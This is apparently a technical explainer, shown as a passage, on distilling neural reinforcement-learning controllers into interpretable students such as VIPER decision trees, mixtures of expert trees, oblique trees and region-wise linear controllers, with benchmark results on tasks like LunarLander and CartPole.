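# Mixtures of experts, soft trees and hierarchical programs as distillation targets for neural controllers

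## Why a single decision tree is sometimes not enough

A policy, or controller, is a rule that maps the observed state of a system to an action. In reinforcement learning, a computer learns a policy by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward at each step, and adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over an episode. The policy is usually a neural network. Neural policies can land simulated spacecraft, make simulated robots run, and play video games, often very well. But a trained network is a long chain of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, so nobody can tell from reading it what the controller will do in an untested state. This is a problem when an engineer wants a guarantee, for instance that two drones will never enter the same cell.

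In distillation, engineers fit a simpler model (the student) to imitate a neural controller (the teacher), then verify and deploy the student instead. The student is usually a decision tree, which applies a series of yes/no tests to the state until it reaches a leaf that holds an action. This works on easy tasks, but on harder ones a tree of manageable size often gets much less reward than its teacher, so researchers have turned to richer students: mixtures of trees, linear controllers assigned to regions of the state space, soft trees and structured programs.

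### What a verifier gains from a tree

An ordinary tree tests one state variable at a time ("is the pole's angular velocity above 0.2?"). These axis-aligned tests cut the state space into boxes, and the policy is constant inside each box. A verifier can therefore treat the policy as a finite list of cases with linear boundaries. A network has far more cases, because each unit that can switch on or off may double the number.

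*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compares how long it takes to compute how far a state can be changed before a controller's action changes. The controllers play a version of the video game Pong whose state is seven numbers rather than an image. For a tree of 769 nodes, the computation took under 2.9 seconds at each of five random states. For a network with the same inputs, Reluplex, a solver built for neural networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and reached its one-hour limit on the fifth, even though it was working to a much coarser precision.

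A tree is also easier to repair. On a toy version of Pong, the same team distilled a 31-node tree with a perfect score and passed it to Z3, an SMT solver (a tool that decides whether logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold together). Z3 found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and may miss the ball. The team added one node at the top of the tree to handle that region, ran the check again, and proved the controller never loses. Each check took under five seconds.

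### How DAgger and VIPER train the student

Behaviour cloning fits a student by recording the teacher's actions in each state it visits and training a classifier on these state-action pairs. The recordings cover only states that the teacher reaches, so a mistake may take the student to a state where it has no training data to guide it back.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Its simplest form runs as follows.

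1. The teacher controls the system for some episodes, and a first student learns from the recorded pairs.
2. The student takes control. The algorithm records the states it visits and asks the teacher which action it would have chosen in each.
3. These newly labelled states join all the earlier ones, and a new student learns from the whole collection.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the algorithm returns the student that does best on validation.

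The training set thus fills up with the places that the student's own mistakes lead to, each labelled with the teacher's way out.

DAgger counts every disagreement with the teacher as equally bad, which is wasteful when the student is small. VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, keeps the loop and adds a weight for each state. It needs the teacher's action values: Q(s, a) is the return that the teacher expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The weight is the spread between the best and the worst action,

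w(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

The weight is small when a pole stands upright and nearly still, because a push either way does little harm, and large when the pole is about to fall, because the wrong push loses all the remaining reward. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) gives an example from trading. Most of the time prices barely move and it hardly matters whether the policy buys, but nearly all the profit depends on its decisions at a few moments, and a simple student has to get those right.

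VIPER uses the standard tree-fitting algorithm (CART) unchanged. At each iteration, it samples states from the collected data in proportion to their weight and fits a tree to that sample. If the teacher has no Q-function, VIPER can use the logarithm of the teacher's probability for each action instead. After the last iteration, it keeps the tree with the best return from all iterations.

On Pong, VIPER produced much smaller trees than unweighted DAgger. It needed 769 nodes to reach a perfect score of 21, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger 3,459. Smaller trees are also faster to verify. The nudging test took under 3 seconds on VIPER's tree and 36 to 40 seconds on DAgger's.

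Dispoto and colleagues point out that both algorithms need to query the teacher throughout training. This is easy when the teacher is a neural policy in a simulator, but impossible when there is only a fixed log of past behaviour.

### Agreement with the teacher and return are different things

Fidelity and return measure how well a student has done. Fidelity is the share of states in which the student chooses the teacher's action, or the average action error when actions are continuous. Return is the total reward the student collects when it runs the system alone. High fidelity does not guarantee high return.

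A student's small errors can compound over an episode. Suppose the student errs in a share ε of the states on the teacher's path, and an episode lasts T steps. The chance of at least one error is at most Tε. After an error, the student may be in unfamiliar states for the rest of the episode and lose up to one unit of reward per step, or up to T units in total. The expected loss can therefore reach T²ε, and Ross and colleagues note that some problems attain this rate. With T = 200, a student that agrees with its teacher 99.9 per cent of the time can still lose 40 of 200 units. At 99 per cent agreement, the bound is 400 units, which is uninformative because only 200 can be lost.

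DAgger improves the bound on lost reward to roughly uTε, where ε is now the error on states that the students visit and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake ends the episode, u is as large as T and the bound is quadratic in T again. VIPER's weights address this case by including the reward lost through each mistake in the error that training tries to reduce. The theory behind the weights assumes a convex training loss, which trees do not have, so for trees VIPER is a well-motivated heuristic.

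The effect of a tree's errors depends on where they occur. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, distilled the policies of a small team of simulated drones into trees with 97.9 per cent fidelity. They wanted to apply safety results verified on the trees to the original networks. Their worst-case bound multiplies the 2.1 per cent disagreement by 200 steps, which allows the networks' accident probability to exceed the trees' by up to 4.2. This bound is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. In simulation, the networks' collision rate was 0.2 per cent, close to the 0.3 per cent risk verified for the trees. Only 7 per cent of the disagreements were close to a possible collision. The chance of capturing every target, which depends on behaviour in the crowded areas where most disagreements occurred,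 differed by 4.4 percentage points.

A student can agree with its teacher more often than another student does and still earn a lower return. Bastani and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which one student disagrees with the teacher in only about one step per episode and earns nothing, while another disagrees in a constant share of its steps and earns a return proportional to the episode length T. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) report a similar result on Pong in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*. A tree trained with VIPER's weighting, but only on states that the teacher had visited, scored −7.6, compared with the teacher's 21.0. They measure fidelity by comparing the distributions of visited states instead of individual actions, and on that measure the failing tree matched a successful one.

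*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, with continuous actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic imitator trained only on recordings can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when the system is stable. With discrete actions, the error grows at most polynomially. This theorem does not cover a tree with constant leaves, because such a tree is not smooth, but a companion result for unstable systems covers every learner that works from recordings alone. Neither result applies to DAgger and VIPER, because they query the teacher and run the system during training.

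### How much return a small tree loses

*DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) measures how much performance is lost when a single tree replaces a neural controller. It compares several kinds of simple policy, including programs trained by its own method. The teacher is a network trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and VIPER distils it into trees of depth at most 6, or at most 64 leaves. On LunarLander, where the controller fires engines to land a craft between two flags, the teacher's average return is 283 and the tree's is 164. On DoorKey, a grid world in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the teacher scores 0.97 and the tree 0.55. On the easy task of balancing a pole on a cart, both reach the maximum of 500.

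These averages come from three training runs each, and the tree's LunarLander score has a standard deviation of 54 across them, so the gap exists but its size is uncertain. The depth limit also matters. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed trees of up to 1,024 leaves on ten tasks, and on eight of them the tree came close to its teacher or beat it. On the other two, both running robots, the tree scored 5,023 against its teacher's 8,898 (HalfCheetah) and 1,815 against 3,917 (Walker2d). Bastani and colleagues had come much closer on HalfCheetah, with 4,014 against 4,189, but their teacher was far weaker and their tree had 9,757 nodes.

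A single tree can often recover lost return by growing larger. But a person can't read a tree of nearly ten thousand nodes, and the Pong timings show that larger trees also take longer to verify. The objection to single trees is therefore about the return they achieve when they are small enough to read and to verify quickly.

One reason a single decision tree may not be enough is that an axis-aligned tree can only approximate a diagonal boundary with a staircase. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a square grid in which the best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. VIPER's tree needs 9 nodes on a 5-by-5 grid and 21 on a 10-by-10 grid, and a finer grid would need more. A single oblique test, which compares a weighted sum of both coordinates with a threshold, is enough for a grid of any size. Oblique boundaries are common in control problems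 because the right action often depends on position and velocity together.

An engineer can sometimes fix this by giving the tree better variables to test. Farooq and Iqbal's trees reached only 78.2 per cent fidelity on raw observations, and adding features such as the distance to the nearest target raised this by 19.7 points. But the engineer must know the task well enough to guess which features will help, and even with these features the trees had about 1,800 internal nodes per drone.

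### Scoring a richer student

To compare richer students across tasks with different reward scales, it helps to ask how much of the tree's loss each one recovers:

share of the gap closed = (student return − single-tree return) ÷ (teacher return − single-tree return).

In an invented example, a teacher earns a return of 300, a single tree 180, and a mixture of trees 270. The mixture closes (270 − 180) ÷ (300 − 180) = 0.75, or 75 per cent, of the gap between the single tree and the teacher. This fraction is 0 if a student does no better than the single tree, 1 if it matches the teacher, and above 1 if it beats the teacher.

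The measure divides by the teacher's return minus the tree's, so it is reliable only when the teacher is clearly better than the tree. In Vasic and colleagues' LunarLander experiments, the teacher returned 190.9 and the best VIPER tree around 215, which makes the denominator about −24. A student that improved on the tree and returned 240 would score roughly −1, while a worse student that returned 200 would score +0.6. Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree also beat its teacher, returning 233 against 149, which they tentatively attribute to the teacher overfitting. A very small positive gap is nearly as bad, because ordinary variation between training runs can then look like a large share of the gap. In all these cases, the raw returns are a better guide.

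### A gate and a set of experts

Most of the richer students have a common form. They contain several simple sub-policies, or experts, π₁ to πₖ, and a gate that gives each expert a weight gᵢ(s) in state s. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The probability of choosing action a is then

π(a | s) = Σᵢ gᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s),

and for continuous actions the policy can blend the experts' outputs directly, as Σᵢ gᵢ(s) πᵢ(s). A single decision tree already fits the pattern: its tests are the gate, and its experts are constant actions. The richer models change one or more of four things.

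Some gates divide the state space with oblique boundaries instead of boxes. Others, such as the one in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026), group states by which stored point is nearest.

A hard gate gives one expert a weight of 1 and the rest 0, while a soft gate blends the experts' outputs. Suppose two experts output steering commands of −1 and +1, with weights 0.6 and 0.4. A hard gate would pick the first expert's −1, but a soft gate would output the weighted average, −0.2. Neither expert outputs that command, so a verifier has to consider both experts at once to predict it.

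An expert can be a constant, a linear formula, a whole tree or a small program. The policy may also have memory, a stored variable such as the current phase of a manoeuvre, so that the same observation can lead to different actions at different times.

| Model | Gate | Hard or soft | Experts | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | Boxes | Hard | Constant actions | No |
| Mixture of expert trees | Linear scores, one per expert | Either | Small trees | No |
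| Regional linear controllers | Cells or boxes | Usually hard | Linear formulas | No |
| Soft decision tree | Oblique tests with graded answers | Soft until hardened | Constant actions or action probabilities | No |
| Modular or hierarchical program | Logical conditions, sometimes a stored mode | Usually hard | Formulas or sub-programs | Sometimes |

### Distilled students and models trained directly on reward

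Researchers can also train a tree or a program directly on reward, without a teacher network, and many published results for these model classes come from direct training. A high return in these results shows that the model class contains a good policy, but not that imitating a given network would find it.

Hu and colleagues' comparison includes DTSemNets, a method that trains an oblique tree directly on reward by gradient descent. It returns 258 on LunarLander, far above VIPER's 164, so oblique trees can evidently land the craft well. On DoorKey it scores zero, while VIPER's axis-aligned trees averaged 0.55. Every axis-aligned tree is also an oblique tree, so better oblique trees exist for DoorKey, but direct training did not find one. Bastani and colleagues saw the same weakness in direct training on the cart-pole task, where a method that trains trees without a teacher reached a return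 of 104 after 200,000 episodes and VIPER reached the maximum of 200.

Distillation can waste a small tree's leaves on states the tree never reaches. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows this on a grid of slippery ice, where it compares VIPER with OMDT, a method that optimises a size-limited tree directly. The teacher often crosses the right-hand side of the grid, so VIPER uses leaves to copy its actions there, but the finished tree is too simple to follow the teacher's route and never reaches that side. OMDT uses leaves only where its own policy goes and, given enough computing time, produces a better tree. There may well be a tree of depth 6 that beats the 164 VIPER achieved at that depth on LunarLander. Better training of a single tree could therefore account for some of the apparent gain from a richer student.

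## Mixtures of expert trees

MoËT, short for Mixture of Expert Trees, trains several ordinary axis-aligned trees and a gate that weights each one according to the state. Vasic and colleagues proposed it in 2019 and published a fuller evaluation in 2022. Mixtures of experts date from 1991, but the usual training method needs experts that gradient descent can adjust, and a tree has no gradient. Much of the work on MoËT went into solving this problem.

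### A linear gate over ordinary trees

In state s, the gate gives expert i a score θᵢ·s, which is a weighted sum of the state variables plus a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

gᵢ(s) = exp(θᵢ·s) ÷ Σⱼ exp(θⱼ·s).

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each expert is a tree whose leaves hold a probability for every action. The mixture combines these probabilities using the general formula, π(a | s) = Σᵢ gᵢ(s) πᵢ(a | s), and takes the action with the highest total.

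Experts 1 and 2 have equal weight wherever θ₁·s = θ₂·s. This equation describes a straight line when there are two state variables and a flat surface when there are more, and either can tilt at any angle. The gate therefore adds the oblique boundaries that an ordinary tree lacks, while each expert makes axis-aligned cuts within the region where it has the most weight.

A hard version, MoËT_h, uses only the expert with the highest weight. The two versions can disagree near a border. Suppose three experts have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first is certain of "left" while the other two are certain of "right". MoËT goes right, by 0.60 to 0.40, and MoËT_h goes left. Vasic and colleagues report that such cases matter little, because training tends to push one expert's weight close to 1 in most of the state space. The hard version also needs no exponentials, because the expert with the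 highest weight is always the one with the highest linear score. The whole policy therefore reduces to comparisons of weighted sums, which an SMT solver can handle.

### How the trees are trained without a gradient

Fitting the experts requires dividing the state space among them, but the right division depends on what the experts can do. MoËT starts from a random gate and alternates between fitting the experts and updating the gate, a scheme known as expectation–maximisation. The data are pairs of a state sᵢ and the teacher's action aᵢ.

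1. For each example i and expert j, the algorithm computes a responsibility, the expert's share of the credit for predicting the teacher's action:

   hᵢⱼ = gⱼ(sᵢ) πⱼ(aᵢ | sᵢ) ÷ Σₖ gₖ(sᵢ) πₖ(aᵢ | sᵢ).

2. It fits each expert's tree afresh on all the examples, and weights every example by that expert's responsibility for it.
3. It moves the gate's parameters a small step up the gradient of Σᵢ Σⱼ hᵢⱼ log gⱼ(sᵢ), which brings the gate's weights closer to the responsibilities.
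4. It returns to step 1, for up to 50, 100 or 500 rounds in the published experiments.

*Mixture of Decision Trees for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Brüggenjürgen, Schaaf and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example of the first step. For one example, the gate assigns three experts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the experts give the correct answer probabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5. The products are 0.70, 0.18 and 0.05, and dividing each by their sum, 0.93, gives responsibilities of 0.753, 0.194 and 0.054. Because the first expert's responsibility is higher than its original weight, the gate shifts towards it in similar states. That expert's tree then gives those states more weight in the next round, and the experts gradually specialise.

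Step 2 requires a small change to the tree-fitting algorithm. An ordinary tree chooses its splits to reduce the Gini index, 1 − Σₗ pₗ², where pₗ is the fraction of examples at a node labelled with action l. The index is zero when all the examples have the same label. MoËT replaces the count of examples with the sum of their responsibilities. Suppose a node holds two examples labelled "left", for which the expert has a responsibility of 0.9 each, and two labelled "right", with 0.1 each. The unweighted index is 0.5. With the weights, "left" has a share of 1.8 out of 2.0, and the index falls to 1 − 0.9² − 0.1² = 0.18. A split that separates out examples belonging mostly to other experts can therefore reduce the index only a little. The weighted shares also become the action probabilities in the leaves of the expert's tree.

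Trees can serve as experts because, once the responsibilities are fixed, the training objective separates into one term for the gate and one for each expert, with no shared parameters. Only the gate's term needs a gradient, and the experts can be fitted by any procedure that accepts weighted examples. Standard expectation–maximisation guarantees that the fit never gets worse from one round to the next. Greedy tree fitting weakens this guarantee, because a new tree can be worse than the one it replaces.

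This procedure replaces the single tree fit in each iteration of VIPER's loop. Vasic and colleagues ran 40 iterations of the loop with up to 200,000 samples. A mixture of eight experts trained for 50 rounds per iteration requires 8 × 50 × 40 = 16,000 tree fits, compared with VIPER's 40.

### The gridworld example

The diagonal gridworld, where VIPER's tree needs more nodes as the grid grows, shows the gate at its best. The teacher in this example is the optimal policy itself, and both students copy it perfectly. On the 5-by-5 grid, whose coordinates x and y run from 0 to 4, the mixture learned two experts separated by the line

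1.06x + 1.11y = 4.

Both experts are trees of depth 0, so each makes no tests and always returns its one action. The mixture chooses left in cells below the line, whose coordinates add up to 3 or less, and right in cells above it, whose coordinates add up to 4 or more. A larger grid changes the numbers in the equation but not the structure. The mixture therefore has three nodes (one test and two constants) at every grid size from 5 to 10, while the depth of VIPER's tree rises from 3 to 5.

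The example is designed to suit the gate. Also, none of its experts is a tree in any meaningful sense, and the same is true of several of the models that did best on the real tasks.

### Results on six small control tasks

The 2019 evaluation covers CartPole, LunarLander, Pong, Acrobot and MountainCar. In Acrobot, a two-link arm swings its tip above a bar. In MountainCar, an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. The 2022 version adds Pendulum, in which the controller swings a pendulum upright and holds it there.

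To give VIPER a fair chance, Vasic and colleagues trained at least five trees at every depth and increased the depth until the trees stopped improving. They then trained mixtures with different numbers of experts and different expert depths. From each family, they kept the models that no other member beat on both return and fidelity. Each return is an average over 100 episodes (250 for CartPole). They also reran the selected models, because the highest score in a large pool is partly luck. The table shows the mixture with the highest return on each task.

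| Task | Teacher's return | Depth at which VIPER stops improving | Mixture with the highest return | Return | Fidelity | Return on second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 200.00 | 8 | 2 constants, soft gate | 200.00 | 99.8% | 200.00 |
| Acrobot | −68.60 | 15 | 16 constants, soft gate | −68.68 | 90.7% | −70.7 |
| MountainCar | −105.27 | 12 | 6 trees of depth 1, hard gate | −96.78 | 91.2% | −99.82 |
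| LunarLander | 190.90 | 20 | 7 constants, hard gate | 261.86 | 54.7% | 247.97 |
| Pong | 21.00 | 30 | 16 trees of depth 21, soft gate | 21.00 | 89.6% | 21.00 |
| Pendulum | −158.13 | 20 | 2 trees of depth 12, hard gate | −120.31 | 97.9% | −177.01 |

On CartPole and Pong, the mixtures and VIPER's trees both reach the maximum return, and the mixtures are ahead only on fidelity (over 99 per cent against 97 on CartPole). On MountainCar, a single tree of depth 5 returned −97.46 on the first run and −98.20 on the second. The best mixture returned −97.88 on the second run, so the two are level. On Acrobot, the mixtures beat the trees on both return and fidelity, and the best mixture nearly equals the teacher. The Pendulum results are inconclusive. The mixture that seemed to beat its teacher by 38 points on the first run fell 19 points short of it on the second, and Vasic and colleagues regard the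 differences on this task as minor.

That leaves LunarLander as the only task with a large difference in return. The best VIPER tree reached about 215, while the best MoËT_h policy reached 261.86, or 248 when run again.

These results provide little evidence about whether mixtures can recover the return that a single tree loses, which is the motivation for richer students. The best single trees equal the teacher on CartPole and Pong and beat it on MountainCar and LunarLander, so the share of the gap closed is not a useful measure on these tasks. The mixtures do have a clear advantage in size. On LunarLander, single trees kept improving until depth 20, but a mixture of seven constant experts with a linear gate did better than any of them.

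### Students that beat their teacher

On LunarLander, the student earns 60 or 70 points more than the teacher it was trained to copy. The teacher was weak, with a score of 190.9 on a task that counts as solved at 200. The student also did not copy it closely, choosing a different action in 45 per cent of states.

In the second run, the selected LunarLander mixtures with higher fidelity to the teacher had lower returns. Six of the ten have experts of depth 17, fidelity of about 75 per cent and returns between 179 and 203, close to the teacher's own score. The other four have experts of depth 0 or 3, fidelity between 54 and 66 per cent and returns between 232 and 257. Evidently, complex students copy the teacher closely enough to reproduce its faults, which simple students can't do.

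Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) offer a similar explanation in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*. They plotted a network's chosen action across the two-dimensional state space of MountainCar and found a needlessly complicated map, with patches of "no acceleration" in places the car never goes. A small tree cannot represent such patches, so its boundary is simpler, and it works slightly better. On MountainCar with continuous actions, their trees scored best at depth 1, and the scores fell slowly towards the teacher's as the trees grew deeper.

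A less flattering explanation is selection. VIPER's loop keeps whichever of its 40 students earns the highest return, and the researchers then choose the best across many model sizes and training settings. Reward therefore influences a procedure that is nominally pure imitation. If very simple students vary a lot from one fit to the next, choosing the one with the highest return amounts to a crude policy search among plausible candidates derived from the teacher. The second run rules out luck in the scoring as the main cause, but it can't distinguish a student that improved because it was simple from one that was the best of many draws. Both effects probably contribute.

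The LunarLander tree that beat its teacher in Ringer and Tokic's experiments had learned from a weak network. On the continuous-action version of the task, the teacher was stronger and scored 262, while the tree scored 236. These scores vary widely between episodes, but the reversal is what we would expect if students overtake only mediocre teachers.

Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, argue that the best tree for a task may differ substantially from the tree that best imitates a network. This is good news for an engineer who plans to deploy the student, because the student is the policy that needs verifying and its return matters most. But a student that agrees with the network 55 per cent of the time is nearly useless for learning about the network, and proving a property of the student gives no assurance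 that the network shares it.

### Oblique boundaries or several experts

MoËT both allows oblique boundaries and replaces one tree with several. Judging by the best models, most of the benefit seems to come from the oblique boundaries.

On CartPole, the mixture's two experts are constants, so the entire policy is one inequality: push right if

2.18 × cart position + 7.22 × cart velocity + 20.64 × pole angle + 25.33 × pole angular velocity > −1,

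and otherwise push left. This rule agrees with the teacher in 99.8 per cent of states, which means that the teacher, a network with a single layer of eight hidden units, had itself learned something very close to a linear rule. VIPER's depth-6 tree was approximating a tilted plane with steps.

The best Acrobot and LunarLander mixtures also use only constant experts. The LunarLander policy computes seven weighted sums of the eight state variables and takes the action attached to the largest. It has 63 gate parameters and seven stored actions. Because LunarLander has only four actions, some experts must share one, and their flat-sided regions can combine into a more complicated shape than a single expert could cover. This benefit comes from the additional oblique boundaries rather than from the trees.

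In principle, a single oblique tree can represent any MoËT_h policy. Finding the largest of k scores takes k − 1 comparisons, and each comparison, θᵢ·s > θⱼ·s, is an oblique test. The tree makes these comparisons first, then applies the highest-scoring expert's tests. For two experts, this adds one node. For seven, it adds six comparisons to every path and could require up to 63 comparison nodes, so the mixture represents the policy more compactly. This matters in practice only if good policies need that many regions.

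Engelhardt and colleagues provide the missing comparison, although they did not set out to test MoËT. They distilled neural policies into single trees, either axis-aligned or oblique, at every depth from 1 to 10. Their most successful training method resembles DAgger but collects new states using the best tree so far instead of the latest one. They count a task as solved when the average return over 100 episodes reaches a fixed threshold.

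| Task | Depth needed, axis-aligned tree | Depth needed, oblique tree |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 1 |
| CartPole | 3 | 1 |
| MountainCar | 3 | 1 |
| LunarLander | more than 10 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 7 | 5 |
| CartPole with swing-up | more than 10 | 7 |

An oblique tree of depth 2 has three tests and four leaves. On LunarLander it has 31 parameters, less than half as many as the seven-constant mixture, while the teacher network has 9,797. At depth 3 the oblique tree also outperformed its teacher. These figures can't be used to rank the two models, because the teachers differ from those in the MoËT experiments and reaching the threshold of 200 is easier than matching the mixture's 248. But they show that one small oblique tree can handle the task on which the mixture had its clearest win. The success of Hu and colleagues' directly trained oblique tree on LunarLander also supports this.

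The oblique trees also needed labelled examples of states the teacher doesn't usually visit, which MoËT gets from VIPER's loop. When Engelhardt and colleagues trained the same trees only on recordings of the teacher's episodes, no tree up to depth 10 solved LunarLander.

Evidence from Atari games also favours oblique tests. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that oblique trees are critical to matching the teacher. However, fitting them involves considering many more candidate features, and the procedure ran out of memory on some games.

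The best evidence for putting real trees behind the gate comes from tasks other than control. Vasic and colleagues tested MoËT on three ordinary classification problems and compared it with single trees and linear classifiers. For predicting fetal health from heart-rate recordings, the best linear classifier was 91.5 per cent accurate, a single tree 93.9 and the mixture 95.5. For predicting whether an adult's income exceeds $50,000, the figures were 82.0, 85.2 and 86.0. In both cases the mixture was slightly more accurate than either alternative. On German credit data, a linear classifier reached 69.3 per cent, the tree 63.7 and the mixture 68.7, so a linear boundary alone accounts for the whole improvement over the tree.

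### How far the evidence reaches

The tasks in the MoËT evaluation are small. Most have states of two to eight numbers, and all have a short list of discrete actions. Pendulum normally takes a continuous torque, but Vasic and colleagues restricted it to three values. CartPole in particular is so easy that scores on it hardly distinguish one student from another. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an ordinary tree with six parameters that scores the full 200 points after learning from a network with 38,531. The six tasks don't include running robots such as HalfCheetah and Walker2d, where Ringer and Tokic's single trees earned only about half their teachers' return. A mixture of trees might recover much of that loss, but the published MoËT results don't show whether it would. The training method would need changes first, because the weighted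 Gini index works with action labels and those robots take continuous commands.

In the closest follow-up, Brüggenjürgen and colleagues adapted MoËT from control to classification problems in which people must be able to read the model. They always use a hard gate, which can optionally be limited to two variables so that a reader can see the regions on a flat plot. They update the gate with a linear regression on the difference between the responsibilities and the current weights, instead of taking a gradient step.

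With three experts of depth 2 (at most 21 tree nodes in total), this model was more accurate than a single tree of depth 4 (at most 31 nodes) on six of eight data sets. On a data set of faults in steel plates, it reached 68 per cent accuracy, against 61 for the single tree. The comparison somewhat favours the mixture, because the researchers searched 500 settings for it and left the single trees at their defaults. They also did not include an oblique tree, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the gate from that of using several experts. Limiting the gate to two variables usually did little harm. Accuracy stayed within about two points of the full gate on five data sets and was higher on two others. On the remaining data set, which contains ratings of car quality, the restriction lowered accuracy by as much as ten points.

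For continuous control, later researchers kept the gate but replaced the trees, and trained on reward instead of imitating a teacher. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, use experts whose action depends on the distance from a typical state. *SMOSE* (2024) tests mixtures of 3 to 32 shallow experts. Performance dropped with fewer than eight, which suggests that having several experts helps when the task is harder than balancing a pole.

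## Linear controllers assigned to regions of the state space

A tree with constant leaves can output only as many different commands as it has leaves, which makes it a poor fit for continuous commands such as torques. Suppose the right command rises linearly from −1 to 1 as a pole tilts from one side to the other. A tree needs 20 leaves to stay within 0.05 of the right command, while one linear formula reproduces it exactly.

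The models in this section divide the state space into regions and give each region its own linear controller. In region i, the action is

a = Wᵢs + bᵢ,

where the matrix Wᵢ holds the weights and bᵢ adds a constant to each part of the action. If the state has n numbers and the action has m, each controller has m(n + 1) parameters. The gate is usually hard, so the command can jump when the state crosses a border.

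Many neural controllers already have nearly this form. Each hidden unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, so while the same units stay active, everything up to the output layer is a single linear formula. The network therefore has one linear piece for each pattern of active units, and the number of patterns can be enormous. A student with a few dozen regions can match the network only if most of those pieces are unnecessary.

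### Trees with linear leaves

Linear model U-trees are axis-aligned trees with a linear formula in each leaf. *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees* (Liu, Schulte and colleagues, 2018) uses them to distil deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate the value Q(s, a) of every action and take the action with the highest estimate. The method builds one tree per action to predict that action's value, then takes the action with the highest prediction. The policy can switch between two actions where their linear formulas are equal, so its boundaries can be oblique even though every test in the trees uses one variable.

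The trees grow as data arrive. The algorithm adjusts each leaf's formula by gradient descent and, when the error stops falling, splits the leaf at the threshold that leaves the least variance in the Q-values on either side.

The table compares the U-trees and a regression tree (CART) with constant leaves. Both were trained on the states and actions recorded during the DQN's training. In Flappy Bird, the player steers a bird between pipes, and the state consists of screen images.

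| Task | DQN teacher | Constant leaves | Linear model U-tree | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −126.4 | −157.2 | −154.6 | 9% |
| CartPole | 175.5 | 100.5 | 145.8 | 60% |
| Flappy Bird | 123.4 | 79.1 | 97.6 | 42% |

The linear leaves probably don't explain this gain. Liu and colleagues also tested M5, an older algorithm for building trees with linear leaves, and it scored lower than CART on all three tasks. On MountainCar, M5 predicted the DQN's values more accurately than any other student (an average error of 0.18, against 0.47 for the U-tree), but its return was still only −178.7. They suggest this is because the training log contains many poor decisions from before the DQN was competent. M5 and CART fit the whole log evenly, while the U-tree's updates favour the recent part.

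Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, use a tree whose leaves compute the action with linear functions. Their teacher is a PPO network that docks a simulated ship from up to 400 metres away. It takes nine inputs and sets five outputs: the force and angle of each of two rotating thrusters, and the force of a sideways one. The distilled tree has 681 leaves with 50 coefficients each, about 34,000 in total, which is roughly a fifth of the network's parameter count. Over 1,000 episodes, its average error on each command was between 7.6 and 9.3 per cent of that command's range. The errors were usually largest far from the harbour, where the tree's commands followed the general course of the teacher's but were noisy. The researchers ran the tree alongside the network to explain its commands, while the network controlled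 the ship.

Collecting balanced data was the hardest part. The procedure started from random states, let the tree steer, and added samples from the episodes that failed, much as DAgger does. Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues later avoided this slow loop in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022) by fixing the order in which the tree tests its variables to match how ship guidance systems work. The resulting trees were more accurate and quicker to build.

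### Adding cells where the critic predicts a low return

A tree divides the state space into boxes. A Voronoi partition instead stores one point, called a codeword, for each region and assigns every state to the region with the nearest codeword. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* uses these regions to distil policies trained with TD3, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous actions. It decides where to add regions using TD3's critic, a network trained alongside the policy to estimate Q(s, a).

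1. The teacher controls the system for 100 episodes, and the algorithm records its states and actions. The first recorded state becomes the codeword of the first cell.
2. The algorithm assigns every recorded state to its nearest codeword. It then fits each cell's linear controller to the teacher's actions in that cell by gradient descent.
3. In each cell, it selects the states that lie more than a set distance from the codeword. For each one, it computes Q(s, Wᵢs + bᵢ), the critic's estimate of the return if the linear controller acts once and the teacher then takes over. It keeps the states with the lowest estimates.
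4. It groups these states with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and tries several numbers of clusters to find the one that separates them best. The centre of each cluster becomes a new codeword with an untrained controller, up to a limit on new cells per round.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat. The last round only fits the controllers.

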